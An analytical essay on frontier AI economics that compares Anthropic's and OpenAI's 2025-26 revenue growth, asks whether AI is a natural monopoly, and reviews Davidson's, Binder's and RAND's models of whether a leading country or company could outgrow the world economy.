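Fast-growing companies usually report a revenue run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached about $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's latest reported run rate is $81 billion, as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). OpenAI's was $50 billion in October, about $20 billion below earlier reports (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

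| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's share of the two | Developer with the top score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1 billion | about $6 billion | about 14% | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | $9 billion | about $21 billion | 30% | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion | about 62% | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion | 62% | OpenAI |

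(OpenAI's January figures are what remains after subtracting Anthropic's revenue from You and Bye's totals for the two companies.)

Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, although its models were not clearly ahead of its rivals'. If OpenAI's revenue grew steadily between January and August, Anthropic caught up with it around the end of March. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best model scored 149.9 at the start of the quarter and OpenAI's scored 154.2, a lag of nearly four months at the frontier's usual pace. Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed the gap in February, but Google and OpenAI held the top scores through March. These differences are within the margin of error, so Anthropic's models may have been level with theirs. Anthropic did not take the record until June, and its share of combined Anthropic and OpenAI sales was about the same in October as in August.

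An average over many benchmarks may miss what customers were buying. Being the best at one valuable task seems to have sold better than being slightly better on average. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead mostly to its early focus on business customers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. It put Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, but the revenue figures are consistent with its estimates.

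OpenAI's lead in sales outlasted its lead in capability by about a year. Rivals began taking turns having the most capable model after late 2024, but OpenAI's sales stayed higher than Anthropic's until early 2026.

A period of weaker models may show up in sales sooner. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47% in the third, to $17 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks its models had become less appealing in practice. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Claude Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. But Astra came out in September, so it can explain only the last few weeks of the quarter. Some of the slowdown was also probably inevitable after sales had more than doubled in one quarter.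 Revenue still rose by almost half, so customers did not leave in large numbers.

Google and Meta sell much of their AI as part of larger businesses, so their AI revenue is hard to separate, but they do report user numbers. In 2025, Meta claimed a billion monthly users for its assistant and Google claimed 650 million for the Gemini app, while OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Meta reached a billion by putting its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, though it never had the best model. A company that already reaches billions of people can evidently win users with a weaker product, but most of these users pay nothing.

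Chinese developers have had less commercial success than their benchmark scores might suggest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that businesses use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models, and that investors have begun to worry about how the developers will make money. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants tighter controls on them, but some have started keeping their best models closed, which partly supports its account.

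Investors do not seem to be betting on a single winner, since they value Anthropic and OpenAI similarly. Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). A week later, its market value was about $1.2 trillion, compared with $1.25 trillion for OpenAI in its last private funding round (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). OpenAI's previous valuation, reported in June, was $852 billion (Fortune, 2026), so investors raised it by almost half while OpenAI was behind in sales. Investors might also value the two companies similarly if they expected one to take the whole market but could not tell which.

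### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could. Frontier AI is a plausible candidate because developing a model costs billions of dollars however many people use it, and a second company has to spend that money again to build an equally good one. The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. Their 2024 paper *Concentrating Intelligence* described fierce competition at the time, but warned that economies of scale could concentrate the market later. They worried about tipping, in which a small lead attracts the customers and money that make it bigger. They also worried that companies might use control of one stage of the business, such as chips or cloud services, to gain an advantage in the next.

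OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate has grown from about $7 billion at the end of 2024 to about $130 billion now. If development costs had stayed the same, there would be room for many more frontier companies, but the leaders have responded to the growing market by spending more. The economist John Sutton described this pattern in 1991. In industries where companies win customers by spending heavily on quality, a larger market leads to larger budgets, and the number of leading companies stays small.

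Those budgets are now the highest barrier to entry. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, and expects $451.6 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030. That is over $100 billion a year, more than its current revenue. Parekh puts OpenAI's compute commitments at about $750 billion. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that a group of countries starting a frontier project from scratch would need about $500 billion over four years. He said that probably no treasury would pay its share without knowing who would buy the model.

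Access to capital also makes compute cheaper. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to compute bought under short commitments, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts. A company that can commit to paying for years ahead can therefore do more research and serve more customers with the same money. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Other companies have access to similar sums. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Google was planning to raise $80 billion. Capital on this scale keeps out newcomers but doesn't give any of the large existing companies a clear advantage over the others.

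There is less evidence that user data locks in a lead. A developer can learn from its customers' requests and complaints, so the most popular product should improve fastest. But OpenAI lost the lead in revenue even though ChatGPT gave it a long head start and it had far more users than Anthropic. Business users may provide better data for the most profitable work, such as long programming tasks with a clear test of success. That would help explain Anthropic's rise, but it would also make total user numbers a poor measure of the data advantage.

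### Why no company has taken the whole market

Customers can switch models fairly easily. A program that sends requests to Claude can often send them to GPT after a small change, and many businesses use both. Switching gets harder as a company builds tools around one model, approves the model's security and signs a long contract. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and that existing customers were spending at least 40% more than a year earlier. This growth shows that customers were using more AI, but not that they were unable to leave, because a customer with a fast-growing AI budget can spend more with Anthropic while also buying from a rival.

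Competition has also pushed prices down slightly. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, or about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. Its best model has the same list price as OpenAI's. One likely reason the cuts have been small is a shortage of compute. A company gains little by undercutting its rival if it lacks the chips to serve the customers it attracts, and Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases suggest that chips are scarce. If the planned data centres end that shortage, a price war becomes more likely.

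Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge for older capabilities. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the frontier on Epoch's index by roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Customers satisfied with that level could have paid little more than the cost of running the model. Customers still spent $17 billion with Anthropic in three months, so many evidently thought the newer improvements, or the reliability and support that came with them, were worth paying for.

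### How many months a model needs to pay for itself

Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop, including experiments and salaries. It brings in $2 billion a month and costs $0.8 billion a month to run, leaving $1.2 billion. If no rival matches the model for five months, that margin covers the full development cost.

Suppose a rival matches it after four months and the price halves, while sales volume stays the same. By then the company has recovered $4.8 billion. Revenue falls to $1 billion a month and running costs stay at $0.8 billion, so the monthly contribution drops by five-sixths, from $1.2 billion to $0.2 billion. Recovering the last $1.2 billion takes another six months, so repayment takes ten months instead of five.

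| Cost of development | Time to repay with no rival | If a rival arrives after four months | If a rival arrives after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| $12 billion | 10 months | 40 months | 50 months |

The bottom row is more worrying for developers. A better model usually replaces the last one within months, so a model that needs 40 months to repay its cost never will, and each generation has tended to cost more.

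Leicht makes this argument about a proposal for allied countries to build open-weight models that stay four months behind the United States. He says American companies worth $1 trillion depend on selling exclusive models and would have only four months to do so before a free alternative undercut them. But he doubts that following would be profitable. A follower that does all its own research spends almost as much as the leader and never has the best model. In the example, a company that spends the full $6 billion and sells only at the halved price needs 30 months to recover the money, even with as many customers as the leader. Following makes commercial sense only if copying is much cheaper than inventing, and Leicht is not sure the leaders will keep their best models available to copy.

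The assumption that the price halves matters most, and recent experience does not support it. Rivals have matched the best American model within weeks, yet prices have fallen only slightly. If the price in the example fell by 3% after four months, repayment would take only a day or two longer. A halving is still plausible if a free model becomes good enough for most paid work, and it would hurt the companies with the biggest commitments most.

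### Selling the best model or keeping it

A company could avoid much of this competition by using its best model only for its own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) suggests that frontier companies themselves expect an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". The phrase comes from Anthropic's *2028*, which applies it to the American lead in compute over China. A company's lead in compute could compound too, but only if it were large, and OpenAI and Anthropic are making compute commitments of similar size. Anthropic also writes in *2028* that calling the competition a race gives a false impression of a finish line, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent lead.

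According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central plan in its prospectus is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its competitors if it fails. That means Anthropic needs to automate AI research to stay in business, but it does not show that whoever automates first will stay ahead.

Withholding a model from customers would free the chips that now serve them. If those were half of a company's chips, then by Tadepalli's formula, moving them all to research would speed up software progress by about 37% today, because the number of human researchers would stay the same. Once AI did all the research, moving the chips would double the pace. Anthropic would lose about $6.75 billion of revenue for each month without sales, at its October run rate. Each extra month of progress would therefore cost it about $18 billion in lost sales today and about $7 billion after full automation.

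Anthropic could afford that for a while. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale brought in $81.3 billion more. Even if its lenders kept the credit available, this would cover only about two years of its compute commitments. Its customers would also have to buy from someone else. If half of their spending went to OpenAI, OpenAI's revenue would rise by about 80%, which it could spend on more chips. Christiano's objection that hoarding deprives a company of income is therefore much stronger against a plan that takes years than against one that takes months.

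Holding the best model back for a few months while selling an older one would cost much less. Anthropic had record sales growth in early 2026, when its public models were up to four months behind on Epoch's index, so a short delay might lose few customers. Companies already do some of this. OpenAI's chief scientist recently published a chart of the company's internal measure of how well its models predict text, on which lower is better. Parekh estimates from the chart that GPT-6 Astra scores about 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.76 and an unreleased model 0.73. If those readings are right, OpenAI's researchers have a model that leads GPT-6.2 Astra by more than GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra, while the company still earns revenue from both older models.

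## Could the leader in AI outgrow the world economy?

A company that won every AI customer today would still control very little of the world economy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate of about $130 billion is 0.13% of a world output of roughly $100 trillion. Yet Tom Davidson thinks a country leading in AI, and just possibly a company, could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he argues that the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without acting aggressively towards anyone. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

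### Why growth might keep getting faster

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Labour limits how fast either can grow, because a country can build more machines but cannot manufacture people to run them.

AGI that could do physical as well as office work would remove this limit. A country could spend its output on chips and robots, which would do the work of more people and produce more output to spend on chips and robots. This loop alone would make the economy grow at a fast but steady rate. But the larger workforce would also do more research, and better technology would let robots and factories multiply faster. Each doubling of the economy would then take less time than the last, which economists call superexponential growth.

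Davidson illustrates this with an equation for a country's output Y after t years, where Y0 is its output at the start and k is a constant:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Under this equation, a country's growth rate is k times its output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two countries have k = 0.01, start with outputs of 2 and 1, and do not trade with or copy each other.

| Year | Larger country's output | Its growth rate | Smaller country's output | Its growth rate | Ratio |
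|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

In year 50 the larger country's output would become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then. As with two AI developers on the same path, the smaller country stays exactly 50 years behind while the gap in size grows enormously.

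A modest lead would turn into dominance only if growth became very fast. Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If the leader stays 14 years ahead and both economies come to double every two years, its lead grows to seven doublings. Its economy is then 128 times as large as its rival's and produces over 99% of their combined output.

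That 14-year lead comes from the relative sizes of the two economies before AGI. A lead of a few months in AI research gives a much smaller advantage. The next table shows this for two otherwise equal economies that follow the same path six months apart.

| Time for output to double | Leader's output relative to its rival's |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 times |
| 4 years | 1.09 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
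| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Today's AI leads would therefore produce overwhelming economic leads only if output doubled every month or so. Davidson thinks even faster doubling is plausible once technology nears its limits, but that is little help in predicting how soon it could happen.

### Why the leader needs half of world output

The equation leaves out trade between countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AGI at once and the United States stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. The United States would also find it hard to gain a larger share by negotiating with countries one at a time, because without a deal it would shrink into irrelevance. A country or bloc with more than half of world output can outgrow everyone else without trade, so it can also insist on trade terms that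 preserve its advantage.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, started from a very small share, and left it with less than a tenth of world output even after it led the Industrial Revolution. Its history shows that a technological leader can greatly increase its share, but not that it can outproduce the rest of the world combined.

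An alliance would need less growth than a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output, though they would lose that majority if Australia alone left. RAND has simulated a contest between two such alliances.

### What it would cost to stop trading

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so, and fast growth would soon make up the loss.

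How soon output recovers depends on how fast it is growing when the break comes. Recovering from a threefold fall takes 11 days if output doubles every week and 19 months if it doubles every year, but 28 years at 4% growth. A leader would therefore want to wait until growth was already very fast, which would give other countries more time to learn from it. The assumption that everyone loses the same proportion also matters. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its own output while everyone else lost half of theirs, its share would fall to 50%.

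Davidson considers a gradual separation more likely, with the leader's output never falling but growing more slowly for a while. The leader's suppliers would still have bargaining power. ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any new chipmaking machines, and if the leader refused, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up. In an online discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that a leader with superintelligent AI could buy ASML, hire away its staff or outbid it for parts. Davidson still expected the leader to need many months to replace what ASML does.

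### Why copying is the strongest objection

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century.

Davidson thinks this objection is the strongest because ordinary sales would spread the technology. Each sale abroad makes the United States richer, but it also helps the buyer's country catch up, which reduces America's future share of world output. The seller has no reason to care about that share. In theory, the government could allow such sales only if foreigners paid for what they would learn, but he thinks this would take very impressive coordination.

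Besides protecting models and research secrets, the government would have to keep other countries from getting even one new chip or robot to take apart, which Davidson thinks is unrealistic. Americans would be poorer in the short run than if they had kept trading, and many would object to shutting out friendly democracies.

Davidson also expects much of the new industry to be abroad. Foreign governments could tax its output, and each generation of robots would build the next one in the same countries. Kokotajlo compared this to colonialism. Europeans built mines, railways and plantations in Africa, the Americas and India, but hosting them did not make the local people powerful. Davidson found the comparison chilling but remained less certain than Kokotajlo that the leader would win.

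Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to make that effort, by extending today's chip controls into a wider ban on sharing AGI with authoritarian countries. Alternatively, a small group could seize power in the United States and use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, which would let it forbid any trade that helped rivals. If the alliance succeeded, the winner would be a group of countries with their own rivalries, so no single country would have outpaced all the others.

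Those allies might worry about being outgrown next. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and after a few more rounds only two people would be left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson's first main answer is that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, because no smaller group inside it would have an equally strong reason to split off. His second is that if the bloc were a single country, its government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. He also suggests that AI might help countries make binding promises never to split.

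### Claiming the resources of space

A country could also pull ahead by seizing resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could in principle produce far more than the entire world economy does today.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the United States reached 90% of world output because it had better technology. Once technology approached its limits, the United States would have little left to discover, other countries would catch up, and its share of output would fall. But if it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, the other countries would have only the remaining 10%, even if they matched its technology.

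It is less clear whether space could also create a dominant country. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if others saw the danger and raced to claim a share. It could do better if early arrivals had a large advantage, or if it convinced other countries that it would respect their sovereignty. One reader of the EA Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that anyone could achieve permanent dominance in space, given radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets. Another guesses that growth on Earth would already have determined whether one country dominates by the time space became important. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory beyond Earth, but a country far ahead of the others might ignore it.

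### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but finds it "surprisingly plausible" that one could. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get a temporary one by automating its research before anyone else, then extend it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging rivals. Since AI systems would by then do far more thinking than people, the company would control almost all the world's intellectual work. A company can also coordinate itself better than a country, so it could more easily avoid deals that helped its rivals catch up.

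It would still need factories, machines and robots. Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at $400 trillion, or four times annual output. No company could buy more than a small part of that, so it would have to build capital that could make more of itself. He generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach

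$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

which is more than the rest of the world has. The true threshold might be lower, because much of the world's capital is presumably buildings and roads that cannot make robots.

Davidson at first thought this unlikely, because he estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AGI arrived. At that pace the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion. By then rivals would have equally good AI and far more factories. Those factories would also give them more practice at building robots, so their technology would improve faster.

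He later decided that he had estimated the doubling time for too early a point. The company has to get ahead in physical capital before its rivals have equally good AI, and they might not catch up until some time after its software-driven intelligence explosion has ended. The relevant doubling time is therefore the one the company could achieve at the end of the explosion, when it would have much better AI than the first AGI and would have had more time to experiment with robots.

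In the scenario Davidson now finds most plausible, the company has about $250 billion of physical capital, a six-month lead and robots that initially double in a month, with later doublings coming faster. It would need 11 doublings to reach $512 trillion. Each doubling would have to take about 13% less time than the one before to fit them all into six months. Davidson would still bet against the company, but less confidently. Other firms might refuse to cooperate without a large share of the gains, and the government would have strong reasons to step in because that much industry could quickly produce weapons.

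Kokotajlo went much further, arguing that even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, and perhaps of months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He used Israel as his example. He first gave it 5% of the world's compute and the United States more than ten times as much, but saw that the United States would then catch up quickly, so he simply assumed that Israel kept a six-month lead. He thought a company might also outgrow the world. It could sell medicines, software and entertainment designed by its AI, then spend the money on raw materials and labour to build factories that could soon expand without outside help.

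They disagreed mainly about speed. Kokotajlo expected the industrial expansion to overlap with the intelligence explosion, so that by the time rivals had comparable AI, the leader would already have most of the world's useful industry. Davidson accepted that the leader would win in that case, but doubted that physical capital would double in under three months so soon after the explosion. Kokotajlo also gave a chance of between 5% and 50% to superintelligent AI being able to develop self-replicating nanotechnology in less than three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%.

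### Why most economists expect much slower growth

Most economists don't expect anything like this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. They typically predicted that the American economy would grow by about 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do every job in an autonomous factory. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, and they typically gave an 80% chance that it would be between 1% and 7%. At 3.5%, output takes about 20 years to double, and a six-month lead amounts to less than 2% of output.

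Their reasons had more to do with how quickly the rest of the economy could use AI than with what AI could do. Electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and businesses are slow to reorganise. Some respondents noted that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth. They answered before most of this year's advances in AI, which might change their view of the 14% but probably wouldn't change their view of how long factories take to build.

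The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have a more formal argument about what they call weak links. As Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out, a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some of the work in an economy and nothing else changed:

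new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here, s is that work's share of the economy, and σ measures how easily more of one kind of work can replace another. The paper sets σ at 0.3, meaning replacement is difficult. With software at 2% of the economy, making it infinitely good would raise output by less than 1%. Doing a third of all work infinitely well would raise output by about 19% (the paper gives 18%). The result is sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75, doing the same third infinitely well would more than triple output.

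In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports 13% by 2040 for the fast case and argues that even this is too low, because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. So Jones and Tonetti agree with Davidson that full automation would make growth explode, and the dispute is mostly about how long it will take to automate the last tasks.

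In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all work and calculates how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own factories, machines and robots. The calculation uses government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, such an economy could double about once a year. Binder's longer calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, allows for costlier mining and energy, construction delays and some consumption, and gets a doubling time of about 2.2 years if factories run around the clock.

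Binder also thinks the few tasks AI still couldn't do would limit growth less than economists expect, because people who lost other jobs could do them. If one task in 20 still needed people, moving the entire workforce to those tasks would allow production to grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is more than four doublings, and Binder expects AI to learn the remaining tasks in the meantime. But this assumes that people can change jobs easily, and an accountant, for example, would need retraining to work as an electrician.

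A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder showed such growth is possible but said very little about how likely it is. Binder does think it would be hard to prevent, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that banned them.

Even under Binder's assumptions, growth would start slowly, because today's economy makes few of the machines that make other machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy production could not double within two years of full automation, even if the country reinvested everything it could without lowering living standards. In Binder's main forecast, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

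A few years of delay matter a great deal to who comes out ahead. Binder calls such a delay a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that is reasonable when the question is whether growth will explode. If output were doubling every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival. If the first doubling took four years and the lead were six months, it would produce only 9% more, and its rival would probably have equally good AI long before growth became fast. Building factories quickly might then matter more than reaching AGI first. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would be better at this. If they are, a country such as China could lose the race to AGI and still end up with the larger economy.

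## When does an economic lead become permanent in a simulation?

Davidson and Binder mostly asked how fast an automated economy could grow. Whether one economy leaves another behind also depends on how it uses its lead. For example, a richer country can buy more chips, and a country that uses more AI can learn more from the experience. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) puts these effects into equations and simulates a contest between two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower.

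Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself, so that the gaps in productivity and income widen until no policy open to the follower could restore the balance in time. The leader need not threaten anyone. The definition depends on the direction of the gap rather than its size, so a bloc that is 30% richer qualifies if its lead is growing by itself, while one that is five times richer with a shrinking lead does not.

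### Three gaps that feed one another

The model tracks the gap between the blocs in technology quality (x), in how much AI labour each economy uses (z, for deployment), and in the hardware available to run it (h). It measures each gap as a logarithm, so 0 means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gaps change as follows:

change in x per year = φ + λ_x·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)

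change in z per year = ξ + ρ·x + λ_z·z − τ·(z − h, if z is larger than h)

change in h per year = ψ + μ·y + λ_h·h

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) is the leader's head start, a boost to growth that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. A six-month head start therefore means six months of extra growth, not that the leader is six months ahead of its rivals. At the middle of Sytsma's range, a six-month head start puts the leader about 28% ahead in each of the three areas.

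Each λ term sets how fast a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative value means that the follower catches up through imitation and its own investment. At −0.14, half of the gap closes in about five years if nothing else affects it. Sytsma always makes λ_z and λ_h negative but lets λ_x be positive. A positive λ_x represents an intelligence explosion in the model, because better AI then helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it.

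The other terms link the gaps to one another. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it (β), and better AI leads more businesses to adopt it (ρ). The income gap, y, pays for more hardware (μ). If deployment outpaces hardware, the shortage slows deployment (τ), and the leader gains data and experience only from the AI it has the hardware to run.

Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investment responds immediately to higher productivity, then y = x + z, or y = x + h when chips are scarce. If investment responds slowly, only 70% of a new productivity gap shows up in income at first, and the rest follows over some years. The model also assumes AI can replace human labour completely.

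### The point at which a lead feeds itself

Suppose the head start is over, chips are plentiful, and both λ_x and λ_z are negative. The technology gap widens only if learning from deployment adds more than imitation removes, so z/x has to be larger than −λ_x/β. The deployment gap widens only if better technology adds more than the follower's adoption removes, so z/x has to be smaller than −ρ/λ_z. Both can happen at once only if

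−λ_x/β < −ρ/λ_z

which is the same as

β·ρ > λ_x·λ_z

The left side is the strength of the loop between technology and deployment, and the right side is the strength of catching up. If the left side is larger, any lead eventually grows by itself, even though the follower is copying the technology all the time. Sytsma describes several scenarios with invented values, and the condition sorts three of them like this:

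| Scenario | β·ρ | λ_x·λ_z | Lead when chips are plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Grows |
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | Shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | Grows |

The "stable gap" fails its own test. It stays stable only because the leader runs short of chips. Deployment then depends on hardware, hardware depends on income, and the condition for a growing lead becomes

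β·μ > λ_x·(λ_h + μ)

For the stable gap, the left side is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the right side is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the lead shrinks. On the logarithmic scale, it halves only about every 32 years, which is why it looks steady over the 20 years Sytsma simulated. Sytsma changed the main parameters by 20% and found that the scenarios almost always ended the same way, but raising μ by 29%, from 0.05 to about 0.064, would make this lead grow. By Sytsma's rough conversion, that means spending 6.4% of output on AI hardware instead of 5%.

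Scarce chips slow the development flywheel but don't stop it. The next table assumes that the leader starts 28% ahead in all three areas and that investment responds immediately.

| Years after the head start | Leader's income relative to the follower's, chips plentiful | Chips scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 2 | 7.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 59 times | 2.7 times |

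The gap takes about 13 years to reach 100-fold when chips are scarce, but when they are plentiful it passes ten-million-fold in the fifth year, which no real economy could do. The equations put no limit on the gap because the follower's rate of catching up stays the same however far behind it is. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the gap would be very large but finite.

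### What happened in 4,000 runs

Nobody knows the right values for most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing nearly all the parameters at random from wide ranges each time. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs, and the gap between them grew in the rest. Of these, Sytsma separately counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

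| Length of head start | Reached a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more common but barely changed the share of runs that converged. This is because, in the equations, doubling all the gaps after the head start has faded also doubles how fast they change. The size of a lead therefore affects how soon it becomes very large, but not whether it eventually grows or shrinks.

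Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λ_x, meaning that AI progress was self-reinforcing. The other 82 reached the gap without an explosion. In 80 of them, the leader kept turning income into hardware. Only two relied on the loop between technology and deployment, because a leader that relies on it usually runs short of chips soon. An online summary of the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 without one.

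### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma draws λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assume self-reinforcing progress from the start. With Sytsma's other ranges, all of these runs diverge, so the high share of diverging runs is mostly a result of the range chosen for λ_x.

About 78% of the runs with a positive λ_x reached a 100-fold gap (1,942 of roughly 2,500), compared with about 5% of the others (82 of roughly 1,500). Someone who accepts all the other ranges but gives self-reinforcing progress a 10% chance should expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time. If they give it a 50% chance, that rises to 42%. The simulation provides no evidence about which of those starting beliefs is right. The EA Forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes experts' disagreement about self-reinforcing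 progress to flawed data and models.

The lower end of the range also makes catching up fairly slow. Sytsma based it on how quickly past research spending loses its value, which standard accounting puts at about 15% a year. Even at −0.30, closing half of a technology gap takes 2.3 years. At the copying rate in Gan's invented example, 10% of the gap a month, closing half would take less than seven months. If AI spreads at close to that speed, the simulation produces too few cases of convergence.

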